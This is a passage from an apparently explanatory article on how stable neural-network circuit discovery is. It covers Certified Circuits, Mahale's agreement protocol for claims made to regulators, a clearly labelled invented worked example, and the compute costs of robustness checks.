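Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced hypothesis tests for circuits, but Méloux and colleagues point out that these apply to a circuit that has already been chosen. One condition in such tests is minimality, meaning that removing any single component makes the circuit worse. If a model contains two interchangeable copies of a component, a circuit with either copy can meet this condition. Meeting it therefore doesn't show that another run would return the same circuit.

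### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their method has four steps:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the dataset and delete each example from each copy with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit in each copy.
3. Include a component if more than a share τ of the circuits contain it, and exclude it if more than τ of them lack it. A statistical test allows for the limited number of copies.
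4. Mark every other component as undecided and leave it out of the circuit.

The guarantee concerns changes to the dataset. Suppose someone changes r examples. The random deletions remove all r of them with probability pʳ, and the change then has no effect on that run. A component's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

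Most image experiments use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the guarantee covers one changed example. Some GPT-2 small experiments use p = 0.99 with the same τ, which covers 59 changes in a dataset of 100 prompts. But deleting each prompt with probability 0.99 leaves an average of one prompt per copy, and none in 37% of copies, so this larger guarantee describes how the search behaves with almost no data.

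The theorem also goes slightly beyond its proof, which shows that most runs would still give the same result for a component, but not that its certified status can't change. In the image experiments, one changed example could lower a component's selection rate from just over 0.95 to just over 0.55. The whole procedure, if repeated on the changed dataset, would then mark the component as undecided.

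The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the penalty, relaxation, ablation or metric. Anani and colleagues tested it on methods that score components individually, not on trained masks. The certified image circuits overlapped by an average of 0.97 across 40 seeds, but the seed only determined which examples to delete.

Trained masks could cause a more serious problem. If a model contains two interchangeable heads and each run keeps one at random, each is selected about half the time. The method would mark both as undecided and leave both out of the certified circuit. A component can therefore be undecided because the model has a backup for it. Anani and colleagues suspect that undecided components are often spurious, and some of their images support this, such as a digital watch circuit that left out neurons responding to hands and wrists.

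Certified circuits reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. However, the test for each circuit used only images from its own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult images, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, so the circuits may be stable, but they don't reproduce what the model does.

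### Mahale's protocol

Mahale proposes a test of the written claim instead of the list of components. An analyst who wants to submit a claim to a regulator would follow five steps:

1. List every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each option.
2. Write and publish a fixed program that turns any circuit into a statement. A language model isn't allowed, because its own variation would add to the variation between circuits.
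3. Run every combination of settings. Compute the share that gives the most common statement, and the flip rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements.
4. Accept the claim only if the share is at least 1 − α, where α is a tolerance set in advance.
5. Report both figures, how many runs failed under each setting, and how the figures change when one setting is held fixed.

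The regulator never has to decide which settings are correct. In Mahale's own study, the most common statement had a share of 41%, well below the 80% that even the loosest tolerance requires.

The share of runs that give the most common statement can make a finding look more robust than it is. If 80% of runs give one statement and 20% give another, two analysts who each do one run would disagree about 32% of the time, which is the flip rate. At a share of 95%, they would disagree about 10% of the time.

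How a study counts failed runs also matters. Mahale's 41% leaves out the more than half of combinations that produced no acceptable circuit. Counting them as not supporting the claim would lower the share to 20%. Both figures are valid, but an analyst who chose between them after seeing the results could easily make a weak claim look stronger.

An obvious objection to testing many combinations is the compute time. Mahale needed only 1,320 searches for 15,840 combinations, because four metrics and three thresholds could use the same ranking of edges. With trained masks, the metric and the penalty are part of the loss, so each combination could need its own run. The multi-granular study reports 350 seconds per run for GPT-2. At that rate, 15,840 runs would take one GPU about 64 days.

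An analyst could also manipulate the list of settings. Suppose 70 of 100 combinations support a claim that needs support from 80%. Adding 50 near-duplicates of the supporting combinations gives 120 out of 150, exactly 80%. Dropping 13 of the combinations that disagree gives 70 out of 87, just over 80%. Requiring a source for each option makes it harder to add near-duplicates but doesn't prevent an analyst from dropping combinations. Mahale published the analysis plan before the main sweep, which at least stops an analyst from choosing the list to suit the results. A standards body could also set the list itself.

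A vague claim is easier to defend. "The behaviour depends on attention heads" would probably hold under any combination of settings, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it. The share of settings under which a claim holds therefore means little unless the study also reports every statement the program could have returned.

Mahale's protocol measures whether analysts would agree. Even perfect agreement doesn't make a claim true, because every combination could lead to the same wrong rule, as many of Drori's runs did. A study therefore also needs tests that compare the circuit with the full model.

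### A worked report with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher trains masks over the attention heads of a small model to find out how it chooses pronouns. The researcher tries every combination of five penalty levels, ten seeds and two relaxations (hard concrete and straight-through gates), 100 runs in total. **All the numbers in this example are invented**, and they are tidier than real results would be. The researcher decides in advance to reject circuits with less than 90% accuracy.

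The table shows how many of the 20 runs at each penalty kept each head.

| | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.003 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.1 | Share of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Head B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Head C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Head D | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Head E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Head F | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
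| Head G | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Heads per circuit | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | |
| Accuracy | 97% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 68% | |

The 20 circuits at λ = 0.1 fail the accuracy rule, which leaves 80. Head C is missing only from rejected circuits. Heads D and E each appear in half of the accepted circuits, but for different reasons. Whether D appears depends only on the penalty. Every run keeps either E or F, and at each penalty E appears in eight of the ten hard concrete runs and two of the ten straight-through runs.

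The researcher then compares pairs of circuits. For two circuits of the same size, nestedness is the share of heads they have in common.

| Pairs of runs | Average overlap | Average nestedness |
|---|---|---|
| Same relaxation, both at λ = 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Different relaxations, both at λ = 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Same relaxation, λ = 0.003 and λ = 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Raising the penalty lowers the overlap from 0.86 to 0.70 because it removes head D. Nestedness is practically the same as between two seeds at one penalty, so the remaining disagreement, over E and F, is no greater than a new seed would cause. Changing the relaxation lowers both overlap and nestedness, so it affects which heads the mask selects.

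A researcher who had trained one hard concrete mask at λ = 0.01 would most likely have written:

> The model chooses pronouns using four attention heads: A, B, C and E.

The 100 runs justify a different statement:

> All 80 circuits that met our accuracy threshold contained heads A, B and C and exactly one of heads E and F. Hard concrete gates selected E in 80% of runs, while straight-through gates selected it in 20%. Circuit size fell from six heads to four as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.03.

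Of the 80 accepted runs, 40 support the claim that E is in the circuit. If the researcher had used only hard concrete gates, 32 of 40 runs would have supported it, or 80%, which meets a 20% tolerance. A second researcher who used only straight-through gates could have reported 80% support for F. Running more seeds would not have shown either researcher that the result depends on the gate type.

In all 80 accepted runs, the mask kept exactly one of heads E and F, but the researcher thought of that description after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new runs. The masks also can't show whether the full model uses both heads. To find out, the researcher could remove E alone, F alone, and both together from the full model, which requires no further training.

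### Which checks are affordable

The next table estimates how long the main checks take for GPT-2 on one GPU. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports 350 seconds for its own node masks and 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning, and the estimates are based on these times.

| Check | Training runs | Node masks | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the settings, cutoff rule, hand edits and tuning masks | 0 | No training | No training |
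| Test several cutoffs | 0 | No training | No training |
| Test on new kinds of prompt and against random circuits of the same size | 0 | No training | No training |
| Remove the circuit from the full model | 0 | No training | No training |
| Search for a circuit for a nonsense task | 1 | 6 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Repeat the search ten times | 10 | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Run the grid from the worked example, or resample the data 100 times | 100 | 10 hours | 3 days |
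| Certify the circuit with 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 4 days | 32 days |

Certification takes much less computation for methods that score each example separately than for trained masks, which have no such scores to store and reuse. Anani and colleagues reused stored scores, so 1,000 searches took only 2.4 times as long as one. They calculate that 53 to 154 runs could be enough for values of τ between 0.7 and 0.9, but only if every run agrees.

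A small group working with GPT-2 can run all of these checks except perhaps certification. With larger models, it can still run the checks that need no training, but it may not have enough compute for repeated runs. Ten runs of Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, for example, would take 11,200 GPU-hours. If that is too much, the group could repeatedly train masks over whole heads and MLP blocks, or study the same task in a smaller model, and say that the stability of the large circuit is unknown.

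If a group has enough compute for only ten runs, five with each of two relaxations would usually be more informative than ten with one. In the invented example, head E appears in eight of the ten circuits found by hard concrete runs at one penalty. With five runs of each kind, we would expect it to appear in five of the ten, and the researcher could see from the difference between the two relaxations that the choice of relaxation needs investigating.
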